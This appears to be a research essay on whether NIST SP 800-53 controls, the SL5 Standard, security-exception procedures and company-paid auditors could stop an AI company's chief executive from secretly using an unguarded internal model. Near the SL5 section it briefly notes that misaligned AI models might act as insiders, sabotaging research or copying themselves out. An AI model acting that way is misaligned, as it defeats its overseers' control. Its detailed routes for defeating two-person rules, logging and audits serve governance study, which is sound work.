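The catalogue has 20 families of controls, such as access control (AC) and audit and accountability (AU). AC-3 requires a system to enforce its access rules, and AC-3(2) is an "enhancement", an addition that strengthens AC-3. Many controls contain blanks, called organization-defined parameters. In the control on penetration testing, for example, the organisation fills in which systems it will test and how often.

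A separate publication, SP 800-37, sets out the risk management framework, the process an organisation uses to choose controls, check them and decide whether a system may run. Suppose the AI company applies it to the research cluster that runs its internal model. The company first rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. SP 800-53B lists a set of controls, called a baseline, for each rating. The high baseline contains 370 controls, according to *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party list from myctrl.tools.

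NIST describes the baselines as a "starting point" that organisations tailor. The company can leave out controls that do not suit the cluster, substitute others that give similar protection, set the values that controls leave blank, and add controls from the rest of the catalogue. It may base these choices on its mission, business needs and assessment of the risks. It records the choices and its reasons in a security plan, which the authorizing official approves.

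Once the controls are in place, assessors compare them with the plan and report what they find. Weaknesses the company intends to fix go into a "plan of action and milestones". The authorizing official then receives the security plan, the assessment reports, the list of planned fixes and an executive summary, according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* web page on the authorization step. If he decides the risk is acceptable, he signs and the system may run. The company monitors the system from then on, and the official updates the authorization from time to time.

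### Who signs

Control CA-6 requires the organisation to have a senior official accept the risk. According to myctrl.tools' *CA-6*, which copies the current text, this includes risk to individuals and the nation as well as to the organisation, as in NIST's glossary. This scope is broader than that of ISO/IEC 27002's definition of a threat. An official who took CA-6 literally would have to consider the coups that Forethought describes.

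A company executive has no clear authority to accept a risk on the nation's behalf. An older version of the control, in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CA-6 Security Authorization*, calls authorization "an inherently federal responsibility" and says the official must be a federal employee. But a company that uses the framework for its own systems has to give the role to someone who works there. The older text also says the official should oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work the system supports. In the example, that would be the chief executive or someone close to him.

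The signature is still useful because a named official has to read about the weaknesses and answer for them later. The official can also refuse to let the system run, which a SOC 2 auditor or an ISO/IEC 27001 certifier cannot do. A head of security who had to sign personally for a cluster with unlogged sessions might well object. But an official who wants unlogged sessions can use the same signature to approve them, much as an official at the Social Security Administration reportedly accepted the risk of a disputed database copy in 2025.

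A company could reduce this problem by requiring a second signature. NIST's authorization FAQ covers joint authorization, where a system has more than one authorizing official. An AI company could make a board member the second official, though the framework doesn't require this.

The officials who accept the risk can also be outside the company, as in FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Under the FedRAMP guidance in ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, the supplier describes the types of change that would affect the risk and government officials approve them, so an executive at the supplier could not approve such a change alone. But FedRAMP would cover the service that an AI company sells to agencies, and probably not the internal model in the example.

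### The controls that could resist a leader

The table lists the controls most relevant to the order. "High baseline" means that an organisation that rates its system as high starts with the control and has to justify leaving it out.

| Control | What it requires | In the high baseline? | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5 Separation of duties | Different people hold duties that would be dangerous together | Yes | Which duties to separate |
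| AC-6 Least privilege | People have only the access their tasks need | Yes | What each person's tasks are |
| AC-3(2) Dual authorization | Two people approve certain actions | No | Which actions |
| AU-9(5) Dual authorization for audit records | Two people approve moving or deleting records | No | Which records, and whether the rule covers moving, deleting or both |
| CM-5(4) Dual authorization for changes | Two people approve and carry out changes to a system | No | Which parts of the system |
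| PM-12 Insider threat program | A team from several departments handles insider threats | Separate from the baselines, because it applies to the whole organisation | Who runs it |
| CA-2(1) Independent assessors | Impartial people assess the controls | Yes | How independent they must be |
| CA-8 Penetration testing | Testers try to break into systems | Yes | Which systems, and how often |

Separation of duties would already make the order harder to carry out. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a copy of the catalogue, NIST advises that people who administer access should not also administer audit functions. In the example, one administrator does both. If the company followed this advice, the chief executive would need one person to create his account and another to keep his sessions out of the logs. NIST claims only that separation of duties reduces the risk of wrongdoing "without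 collusion", and the control also fails if both employees obey the chief executive's order.

Least privilege also gives an assessor grounds to object, because a chief executive rarely needs an unguarded model to do his job. But he has a large say in what his job is. He could tell the assessor that he has to try the company's most important product himself, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

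### Two approvers with the same boss

Dual authorization, also called two-person control, seems to fit the example best. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, reproduces NIST's text for this control, AC-3(2). It requires an organisation to "enforce dual authorization" and leaves a blank for the commands or actions that need it. A company might fill the blank with "deleting the production database". It would then have the control and could prove that it works, but one administrator could still create the chief executive's account.

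The other half of the order, keeping the sessions out of the logs, needs a different control, CM-5(4). According to *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a web copy of that control, two qualified people must approve and implement changes to the parts of a system that the organisation selects. Those parts would have to include the logging settings. AU-9(5) is less suitable because, as Tenable's *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization* shows, it covers the movement and deletion of audit records, and an administrator who turns off logging before the first session has no records to move or delete.

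Suppose the company adopts AC-3(2) and CM-5(4) and fills in both blanks well. An administrator can no longer carry out either half of the order alone. The chief executive now needs two people, and he has at least three ways to deal with them.

The simplest way for a leader to get around a two-approver rule is to instruct both approvers. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one-in-five chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 36%, compared with 20% for a single administrator. That improvement is worth having, but the two are unlikely to decide independently when they have the same boss and have heard the same reassurance from the lawyers.

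The chief executive can also replace an approver who refuses. NIST suggests rotating the duty among different people to reduce the risk of collusion. This works well against two colluding engineers but less well against the chief executive, because every new approver also reports to him. With rotation, though, more people hear about the order, and one of them may tell the board.

The third way is to remove the control through tailoring. The company takes the research cluster's logging settings off the list of changes that need two approvals, citing the confidential deal. The authorizing official approves the revised plan. Next year's assessors compare the cluster with the plan and find that they match. They would notice the missing safeguard only if they compared the new plan with the old one, and they would then have to ask who wanted it removed.

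Some technical designs make the first two ways harder. For instance, an approver might work for another organisation, or the system might immediately send the board a copy of every approval. AC-3(2) allows such designs but does not specify whom the approvers work for.

### Insiders and the people who look for them

PM-12, the insider threat program, covers harm by people who already have access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the usual US government definition, which comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force. The definition describes an insider who uses "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the security of the United States. It makes no exception for rank, so a chief executive who used his own account to do that kind of harm would qualify. If he worked only through an administrator, the administrator would be the one using the access, perhaps unwittingly,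 and an investigator would have to ask who gave the administrator the order.

NIST's explanation of PM-12 is mostly about employees. It recommends monitoring employees' computer activity and using personnel records, because patterns of "disgruntled behavior" come before some insider crimes. A founder who wants more control over his company may not be disgruntled. The head of a government agency designates the senior official in charge of the insider threat program. If a company copies this arrangement, the chief executive appoints the person who would have to investigate him.

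The rules for assessors have a similar weakness. CA-2(1) requires assessors who have no conflicts of interest and do not assess their own work. They may be outside contractors or staff from another part of the organisation. The authorizing official decides how independent they must be for each system and whether he can rely on their results. This makes sense when he wants an accurate picture of the risk, since a minor system does not justify an expensive outside team. But if he ordered the bypass himself, he also decides how independent the people looking for it must be.

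### Who can compel the use of a control

Dual authorization appears at least three times in the catalogue, but NIST's baselines don't include one of these controls, AC-3(2), at any level, even high. A company can therefore rate its cluster as high, apply the whole baseline, and still let one administrator carry out the order. Thousands of different systems use the baselines, and there are good reasons not to require the control for all of them. Two approvals slow down urgent repairs, and NIST warns organisations to consider the danger where safety depends on an immediate response, so a hospital and an AI company may reasonably make different choices.

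A customer or a law can take that choice away. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* describes a requirement in another NIST publication that two people authorize critical or sensitive operations affecting "controlled unclassified information", sensitive government information that is not secret. If an agency wrote this requirement into a contract, the supplier's chief executive could not drop it without breaking the contract. However, the requirement would protect the government's information, which would not normally include an AI company's own unreleased model.

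The catalogue also contains little about anyone above the chief executive. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a third-party comparison, found no SP 800-53 control that requires an independent board, reporting to the board, or a whistle-blower hotline. SOC 2 includes the board in its criteria and suggests a hotline. This gap matters less in the federal government, where inspectors general can investigate agency leaders, but adopting the catalogue does not give a company an equivalent office.

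### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard as an "overlay", a document that adapts SP 800-53 to a particular purpose by selecting controls, filling in blanks and adding advice. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND for security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. The standard compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

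The overlay counters that kind of opponent with controls that the high baseline leaves optional. One is dual authorization, with emphasis on operations involving the company's most valuable models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. One of the two approvers for operations on a model's weights must be a "custodian" with the highest of five levels of clearance. The standard also calls for technical enforcement, such as splitting a secret so that neither approver knows enough to act alone.

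Some of the hardware measures would bind a leader too, because an order from the chief executive would not change them. The weights sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where a physical limit on outgoing data makes it impractical to copy a large model. The chips there run only code with an approved cryptographic signature, even if someone has full control of the computer around them. But a chief executive who wants to use the model rather than steal it could do so through an approved interface, and his session might never come close to the limit on outgoing data.

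The standard lists insider threats among the ways an attacker might get in. It also classes misaligned or compromised AI models as "a distinct form of insider threat", because they might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. This version has no measures specific to misaligned AI, but later versions are expected to address the subject more directly. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a draft online tool for selecting controls, offers "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional assumption. Another optional assumption is that construction firms can't be trusted, and two more are still placeholders.

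The company assigns "every position" one of the five levels, based on its access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. More access brings deeper background checks and closer monitoring. The standard neither names leadership as an insider threat nor excludes it. A chief executive holds a position, so he would presumably have a level. But if the company considered only his own access, his level could be low, and he would receive less scrutiny than the engineers he can give orders to. The standard leaves detailed definitions and difficult cases to a separate framework, so its text does not settle how a company should treat him.

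Other parts of the standard depend on the company's good faith. The company sets the capability threshold above which a model needs protection, and could set it just above the capabilities of the model in the example. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager certifies that its buildings meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They are writing about buildings, but their doubts apply at least as strongly to an order from the security officer's own boss.

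Leaders of AI companies may have influenced the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI lab decision-makers among more than 50 participants. Their experience probably made the standard more practical, and a company is more likely to adopt rules that it helped to write. The stated aim was to resist foreign states, so it would be unfair to conclude that these participants kept the standard from treating leadership as a threat. But a foreign state could recruit or blackmail a chief executive, which would be a good reason for a later version to name chief executives as a possible threat.

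### NIST's own overlays for AI

NIST (2026) is preparing a series of overlays for AI systems and published a draft outline in January 2026. The planned series has an introduction and four volumes, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers, and AI agents. NIST planned to release the first drafts by mid-2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The outline deals mainly with predictive AI, and its two examples are a system that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants. NIST matches known attacks on AI systems with controls from the catalogue. The outline's assumptions and lists of controls do not name any group as insiders, whether engineers or executives. It is therefore unclear how the finished overlays will treat leaders, particularly as the volume for developers has a different subject.

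The outline is written for organisations that have already applied the moderate baseline, which includes separation of duties and least privilege but not dual authorization. Its proposed additions include penetration testing, but not dual authorization (AC-3(2)), dual authorization for moving or deleting audit records (AU-9(5)) or an insider threat programme (PM-12). NIST calls the list incomplete and has asked readers to point out gaps. The volume for AI developers would be the natural place to require two people to approve access to an unguarded model, and to say whether both may work for the person requesting it.

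## Security exceptions granted to executives

A security exception is permission to break a particular security rule for a stated reason, usually for a limited time. (This is different from the "exception" that a SOC 2 auditor records when a control fails.) Organisations sometimes have good reasons to grant security exceptions, and many have a procedure for it. That procedure may be the easiest way for the chief executive in the example to get unlogged sessions, because nobody has to hide anything.

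### From the request to the review

The software company GitLab, for example, publishes its *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process* in its internal handbook, which is public. An employee files a request with the security assurance department. The employee's department head or the people who maintain the rule approve it first, depending on the type of request. The team that owns the policy then reviews it, while compliance staff check whether it would cause problems with outside requirements.

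An approval must include recommended compensating controls, which are substitute safeguards that reduce the potential harm. For example, someone who gets administrator rights over an important financial system may have to accept having their activity there logged and reviewed. Staff record the exception in a central list, often called an exception register, and review the exception shortly before it expires. An extension requires a new request and approval.

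Other organisations set firmer limits. Kean University's *Exception Management Policy* caps exceptions at 12 months and requires an updated risk analysis for each renewal. The university's security staff check the register every quarter.

A chief executive using GitLab's procedure would probably explain that he is working on a confidential deal. A sensible policy owner might then suggest keeping the logs but letting only a board member read them. The chief executive would have to explain why that was not enough, and it is useful for someone to ask him. However, his rank can undermine the procedure in at least three places.

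At GitLab, if someone appeals against a decision on an exception, the legal department writes an opinion on the risks, and the chief executive and chief financial officer make the final decision. Under UT Health Science Center's *Security Exceptions and Exemptions to ITS Standards Practices Controls* (2016), when the risk is higher than acceptable, the level of risk determines how senior the approver must be. Both rules suit requests from junior staff, because a senior person can weigh the risk against the needs of the whole organisation, but they don't suit a request from the chief executive. Only the board ranks above the chief executive, and GitLab's appeals don't go to the board.

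A law can name the approver instead. Under a cybersecurity rule in New York State's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, a financial company that finds it infeasible to encrypt stored confidential data may use other safeguards, but its chief information security officer must approve them in writing and review them at least once a year. The chief executive, who may well be that officer's boss, cannot give the approval instead.

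An executive's exception can also remain in effect after it expires. An administrator will remove an engineer's expired access despite complaints, but may find it easier to leave the chief executive's in place than to take something away from the most powerful person in the company. The register then lists the exception as expired while the executive still has the access.

The chief executive may also phone the administrator instead of filing a request. The administrator then hears an instruction from the boss and may not think of it as an exception.

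### What an auditor makes of an exception

According to Dark Reading, a security news site, heads of security spend a lot of time granting exceptions, tracking them and explaining them to auditors. Its example is a password that nobody has changed for two years, because changing it across the network would take six weeks of dedicated work. An auditor will want to see the paperwork for such an exception. If the request, approval, compensating control and expiry date are properly documented, the auditor can treat the exception as evidence that the company's procedure works.

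The State of Indiana's *Exceptions Management Policy* describes a process for "accepting the risk created by noncompliance" with the state's IT rules when there is an authorized business reason. A system can therefore break a rule and still comply with the policy. The chief executive's exemption from logging could even count in the company's favour, much like a formal risk acceptance under ISO/IEC 27001, unless the auditor asks whether the approver was free to refuse.

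An auditor will usually miss an undocumented exception, like access without a ticket, unless they compare the records with the live system. Suppose the register lists 12 accounts that are exempt from logging, but the logging system exempts 13. The unlisted account deserves more of the auditor's time than the other 12 combined. The comparison won't reveal the exception if the administrator restored the setting before the auditor arrived, unless the system keeps a history of its settings.

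Companies have an incentive not to record the security exceptions they grant to executives, because an auditor can question each one that is recorded. If a company grants 30 exceptions by phone and records none, its register looks clean. An auditor should probably find an empty register more worrying than a long one, since executives themselves say they often ask for exceptions.

### How often executives ask

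MobileIron, which sold security software for mobile devices, published a study called "Trouble at the Top" in 2020. According to Mobile Helix's *Who is putting security at risk?*, the research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 300 IT decision-makers and 50 top executives in February and March of that year. Bitdefender's *Executives Bypass Security Protocols* quotes the main question, which asked how many times in the last year respondents had "requested to bypass one of your organization's security protocols". Of those who answered, 76% had asked at least once: 18% once, 28% two or three times, 14% up to five times and 16% more than five times.

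If the figures describe the 50 executives, as most accounts of the study state, 76% is 38 people. Even a perfectly random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The executives' complaints were also rather ordinary. Infosecurity Magazine's *C-Level Executives the Weakest Link in Organizations’ Mobile Security* reports that 68% felt IT security compromised their personal privacy and 62% that it made their devices less usable. Wanting to keep family photographs from the IT department is very different from wanting to use a dangerous AI model in secret.

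Ivanti, another seller of security software, surveyed a larger sample for its *Executive Security Spotlight* (2023): 454 executives, 902 security professionals and 5,202 office workers in nine countries in late 2022. It found that 49% of top executives had asked to bypass at least one security measure in the past year, although 96% of leaders said executives at least moderately supported their organisation's security efforts.

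Both companies sell products that look more necessary if executives seem reckless, and Ivanti's presentation shows some bias in that direction. Its opening page states that more than one in three leaders (35%) have clicked on a phishing link (a link in a message designed to trick the reader). A later page applies that figure only to leaders who had been targets of phishing. Since 47% of leaders had been targets in the previous year, the share of all leaders who clicked would be closer to one in six.

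The figures on bypass requests also do not separate a request for a shorter passcode from a request to switch off logs, or show how often staff agreed. But executives have little reason to invent embarrassing behaviour of their own. The surveys are good enough to show that such requests are common, but not how many are dangerous.

Ivanti also suggests that security staff give in because they may feel uncomfortable refusing the people who control their budgets and jobs, and because an exception made "just this once" is hard to refuse the next time. This is the company's interpretation rather than a survey result, but it is plausible and applies directly to the administrator in the example.

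### The Defense Secretary's phone

In 2025, an outside reviewer investigated US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had set a security rule aside. On 15 March, a few hours before US air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, he used his personal phone to send the planned launch and strike times to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist from *The Atlantic* whom another official had added by mistake. After the magazine published the story, two senior senators asked for a review. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Defense Department's watchdog, reported its findings in December.

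The department prohibits using personal phones for official business and unapproved apps for nonpublic information. It allows exceptions only in an emergency or for another critical need, when official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable and the use serves the government's missions. Hegseth would have had trouble meeting the condition about official channels, because he was in a secure room at his home with several means of secure communication.

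It was also unclear who could have approved an exception. The instruction allowed the secretary's office to grant one, but gave no procedure. A 2023 memorandum required final approval from the department's chief information security officer, who ranks well below the secretary. The department left this requirement out when it updated the instruction on 12 March 2025, three days before the strikes. The department's acting chief information officer acknowledged confusion about the criteria and process for exceptions and about who approves them, and agreed to fix it, according to a companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025).

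The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that Hegseth had not complied with the rule on phones and apps. It could conclude much less about whether he had revealed secrets, because it accepted that, as secretary, he had authority to decide what is classified. Some of his message matched an email that the military command had marked as secret, but Hegseth wrote that he had determined "in my sole discretion" that the details were unclassified or safe to declassify. It is much harder for a reviewer to hold a leader to a rule that depends on the leader's own judgement than to a fixed rule.

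The investigators had little evidence to work with. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement, and his office refused to hand over the phone. The department provided screenshots from 27 March, but Signal had automatically deleted the message about the strikes by then, so the investigators had to rely on *The Atlantic*'s transcript. If the journalist had not been in the chat, they would not have had a full record and probably would have had no reason to look for one.

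The DoD Office of Inspector General also found that Hegseth and his office had broken the record-keeping law, which requires officials to copy such messages to an official account within 20 days. A department lawyer objected that another participant had set the deletion timer, that Hegseth had been busy and travelling, and that staff had saved the remaining messages in time. The inspector general replied that the lawyer had provided no documents to support these claims.

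The report contains no recommendation about Hegseth himself. The inspector general called his use of Signal one instance of a department-wide problem and relied on the companion report's proposal to train senior officials better. In 2021, the same office found that the head of the Defense Digital Service, a much smaller unit, had used an unauthorized messaging app, and it recommended that the Secretary of Defense take appropriate action. The two reviews were of different kinds, but in Hegseth's case the person who would usually receive such a recommendation was the subject of the review. Hegseth's spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration", which Defense One (2025) rebutted by quoting the finding that Hegseth had not complied.

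An appendix describes an episode closer to the chief executive's order. At Hegseth's request, an aide had the communications team build a system that let him use his personal phone from inside his secure office, where phones are not allowed. A cable connected a keyboard, mouse and monitor in the office to the phone outside. The team considered this consistent with the security rules, and Hegseth said he wanted it for non-official messages. The system may have been a good compensating control, but staff installed it in late February and removed it by late April, so the DoD Office of Inspector General never saw it in use and could not determine whether it met the requirements.

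### When an exception makes sense, and how to keep it checkable

Executives do have unusual needs. In Ivanti's survey, 47% of leaders knew they had been phishing targets in the past year, compared with 33% of office workers. That could justify a separate device or an account left out of the company directory, but it is a poor reason for weaker protection. A chief executive who travels constantly may lose the phone that confirms his logins and need another way to log in within the hour. During a cyberattack, he may have to act before the usual approvers are awake.

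The approved tools can also be inadequate. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General found that some staff turned to unauthorized video apps early in the COVID-19 pandemic because parts of the department were unprepared for remote work. If a company refused every exception, people with real needs would find their own workarounds, which nobody would record.

A company can therefore allow exceptions for executives, but it should grant them in a way that lets an outsider reconstruct them later:

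- Someone records the exception before it begins or, in an emergency, within a fixed time afterwards, like the 20 days for copying official messages.
- The approver does not report to the person who asks. For a chief executive, that means a board member or somebody outside the company.
- The executive cannot switch off the compensating control, or order a subordinate to do so unnoticed.
- The system ends the access automatically on the expiry date, so no administrator has to confront the boss.
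- The auditor gets the list of exemptions from the system itself and compares it with the register.

An exemption from logging is harder to justify than the others because it removes the evidence an auditor would use to check how the executive used their access. A company could rule it out for everyone and protect confidential work by limiting who can read the logs.

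## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they examine

In most SOC 2 examinations and ISO/IEC 27001 audits, the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Few auditors would knowingly lie for a client, but money can sway their judgement without anyone intending it. For example, an auditor who finds that the chief executive's sessions are missing from the logs has to decide whether to call this a serious failure or a minor lapse.

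### What the company can offer or withhold

Management can influence an audit before it begins by asking several firms how they would treat unlogged sessions and hiring the one with the most convenient answer. Choosing or replacing an auditor to get a favourable conclusion is called opinion shopping. It can work even if every firm answers honestly, because some firms are stricter than others.

A low fee also limits how much an auditor can discover, even if no one asks for a favourable report. An auditor paid for two days' work cannot compare every account on a research cluster with its approval ticket, and will probably not find the chief executive's account.

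Once the audit is under way, the auditor has a financial reason to keep the company as a client. The company will need another report, and it may also buy software or advice worth more to the auditor than the audit. Management can threaten to hire another auditor, but it rarely needs to because the auditor already knows this.

### When leniency pays

A simple inequality describes the temptation. An auditor gains by leniency when:

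*chance of losing the client × value of future fees > chance of getting caught × penalty*

The first term is how much a strict report raises the chance of losing the client. The penalty includes fines, lawsuits and the loss of other clients. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Expected loss from a strict report | Expected loss from a lenient report | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
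| An engineer skipped an approval | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 | 4% × $500,000 = $20,000 | No |
| The chief executive ordered the bypass | 50% × $100,000 = $50,000 | 1% × $500,000 = $5,000 | Yes |
| The chief executive ordered it, but an outside body assigns and pays the auditor | 0% × $100,000 = $0 | 1% × $500,000 = $5,000 | No |

The second row differs from the first for two reasons. A finding about the chief executive embarrasses somebody who can have the auditor replaced, so the client is more likely to leave. And if the administrator left few records, nobody is likely to discover later that the auditor was too lenient. An auditor who is reliably strict about engineers could therefore still be too lenient about leaders.

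The inequality leaves out professional pride, which makes many auditors stricter than it predicts. It also leaves out the cost of the work. An auditor who has already decided on a favourable conclusion can save money by skipping the tests, which makes leniency more attractive.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment changes what auditors report comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must send the state regulator a yearly audit that includes emissions measurements. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

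The old system had safeguards. An audit firm could examine the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the measurements they reported.

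For the plants in the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

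Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of the other plants, whose auditors did not expect the visits. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
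| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors in the treatment group still reported far more readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

Some firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new scheme than at a plant that had hired them. The new scheme attracting more honest auditors therefore cannot fully explain the change. Duflo and colleagues tested a theory from earlier research that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Their results suggest that much of the bias disappears when the incentives change.

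Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

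### Which part worked, and whether it would work for security

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The auditors' readings rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and change nothing. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checking.

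A security regulator that copied only the central payment of auditors might therefore achieve little, because an AI company that could still choose its auditor could look for a lenient one.

Repeating an auditor's work is also harder in security. A polluting factory will probably still be polluting ten days later, so an engineer can measure it again. A second assessor can also recheck a list of accounts or the current logging settings, but neither assessor can recover a session the system never recorded. Rechecking would work best for access that persists, and would need protected records of past settings for everything else.

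The regulator in Gujarat also decided which pollutants auditors had to measure, and it could have a plant's utilities cut off, as happened to about one plant in ten in the year before the study. SOC 2 has no such regulator, so management can leave the research cluster out of scope, and even an auditor with perfect incentives would then miss the chief executive's account on it.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that the effect could fade if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI company. The experiment shows that payment can corrupt an audit system even when it formally requires certification, rotation and penalties, and that better incentives can repair much of the damage. It did not measure how many security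 auditors misreport.

### Who checks the security auditors

The AICPA oversees the peer review of accountants who perform SOC 2 examinations, and organizations it approves administer the reviews. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, a firm can pass, pass with deficiencies or fail, and its next review is normally due three and a half years after the end of the year covered by the last one.

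Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm issues 500 SOC 2 reports between two peer reviews and the reviewer reads five of them, or 1%. In Gujarat, the engineers rechecked 20% of the readings, and they did so by measuring the pollution again, whereas a peer reviewer mainly reads the auditor's file. That file can look complete even if the company gave the auditor a list of accounts that left out the chief executive's.

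New audit firms can sell reports for a time before anyone has reviewed their work, according to Lema AI, a vendor. Penalties can also be light. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes a settlement over an audit of an employee benefit plan, in which the AICPA alleged that an accountant had failed to obtain enough evidence, among other faults. The accountant neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but received an admonishment and had to complete 21.5 hours of training, among other conditions. The case did not involve SOC 2, but it suggests that the penalty in the inequality can be small.

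The AICPA's peer review board has been watching firms that produce large numbers of SOC 2 reports with outside software, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA planned to expand its oversight of SOC 2 peer reviews from 1 June 2026, according to CertPro, another vendor. More frequent and more careful reviews would raise the chance of catching a lenient auditor, but the company would still choose and pay its auditor.

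The impartiality rules for ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers address the sale of other services to the companies they audit better than peer review does. But a company can still choose among accredited certifiers and replace one it finds too strict.

### Cheap reports and the Delve allegations

Software companies now sell tools that collect audit evidence automatically, and some also arrange the audit. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a blog, puts the price of one SOC 2 package from Vanta at about $5,000. Software can gather in minutes what once took an accountant days, so a low price doesn't prove that an audit is poor. The researchers in Gujarat could compare prices with the cost of taking the samples. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for SOC 2, so it is hard to say which prices are too low to pay for real testing.

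Some companies sell both the software and the audit. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes a company whose own accounting practice assigns an auditor on the first day. It reports that customers finish SOC 2 audits up to 60% faster. Involving an auditor early may reveal problems sooner, but a strict report could also cost the firm a software subscription, so the client's value in the inequality is higher. The profile states that the practice undergoes peer review, and nothing in it suggests misconduct.

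The most serious dispute concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In the Substack post *Delve* (2026), the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing conclusions that auditors approved without proper checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes further allegations that conclusions existed before the audit period had ended and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews or logging. Access reviews and logging are among the controls most likely to reveal what the chief executive's account can access and how it has been used.

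Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company automates audit preparation and does not issue reports. Delve has also said that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the post called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Its founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

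The start-up investor Y Combinator nevertheless removed Delve from its programme, which one founder described as "parting ways". UDLAP, a Mexican university, summarizes a TechCrunch article from 4 April 2026 in which Delve promised to drop substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free new audits. Delve's chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve's response suggests that it recognized problems with some of the auditors, but doesn't establish that it faked anything.

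Lema AI reports that the AICPA said it would take action against members if auditors were found to have broken professional standards, lacked a licence or not enrolled in peer review. Analytics Drift, a small news site, found no formal action by the AICPA or a regulator as of 4 April. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by the law firm Jackson Lewis on Mondaq, describes the matter as still unfolding and adds that there is no way to tell how widespread such practices are. The allegations therefore can't be used to estimate how often SOC 2 reports are false.

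Whatever the truth about Delve, a platform that refers clients to a network of auditors changes the auditors' incentives. An auditor who offends a client usually loses only that client, but one who offends the platform could lose every client it refers. If, again for illustration, a platform sends an auditor 40 clients worth $100,000 each in future fees, even a 5% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $200,000. The platform wants its customers to get their reports quickly.

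### Whether reputation and liability keep auditors honest

Auditors can reasonably reply that a scandal could cost them far more than any single client is worth, because customers value a report only if they trust the firm that signed it. A frontier AI company would probably hire a large, well-known firm with a great deal to lose. Suppose a scandal would cost that firm $100 million, and a strict report carries a 50% chance of losing $1 million in future fees. A 1% chance of getting caught is then enough to make leniency unprofitable, because the firm would lose an average of $1 million to protect an average of $500,000 in fees.

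Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to be a better check on auditors in markets with a few large audit firms.

But auditors can also gain a reputation for leniency, which attracts clients who want a favourable report. The paper notes that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies seemed to have more business at stake.

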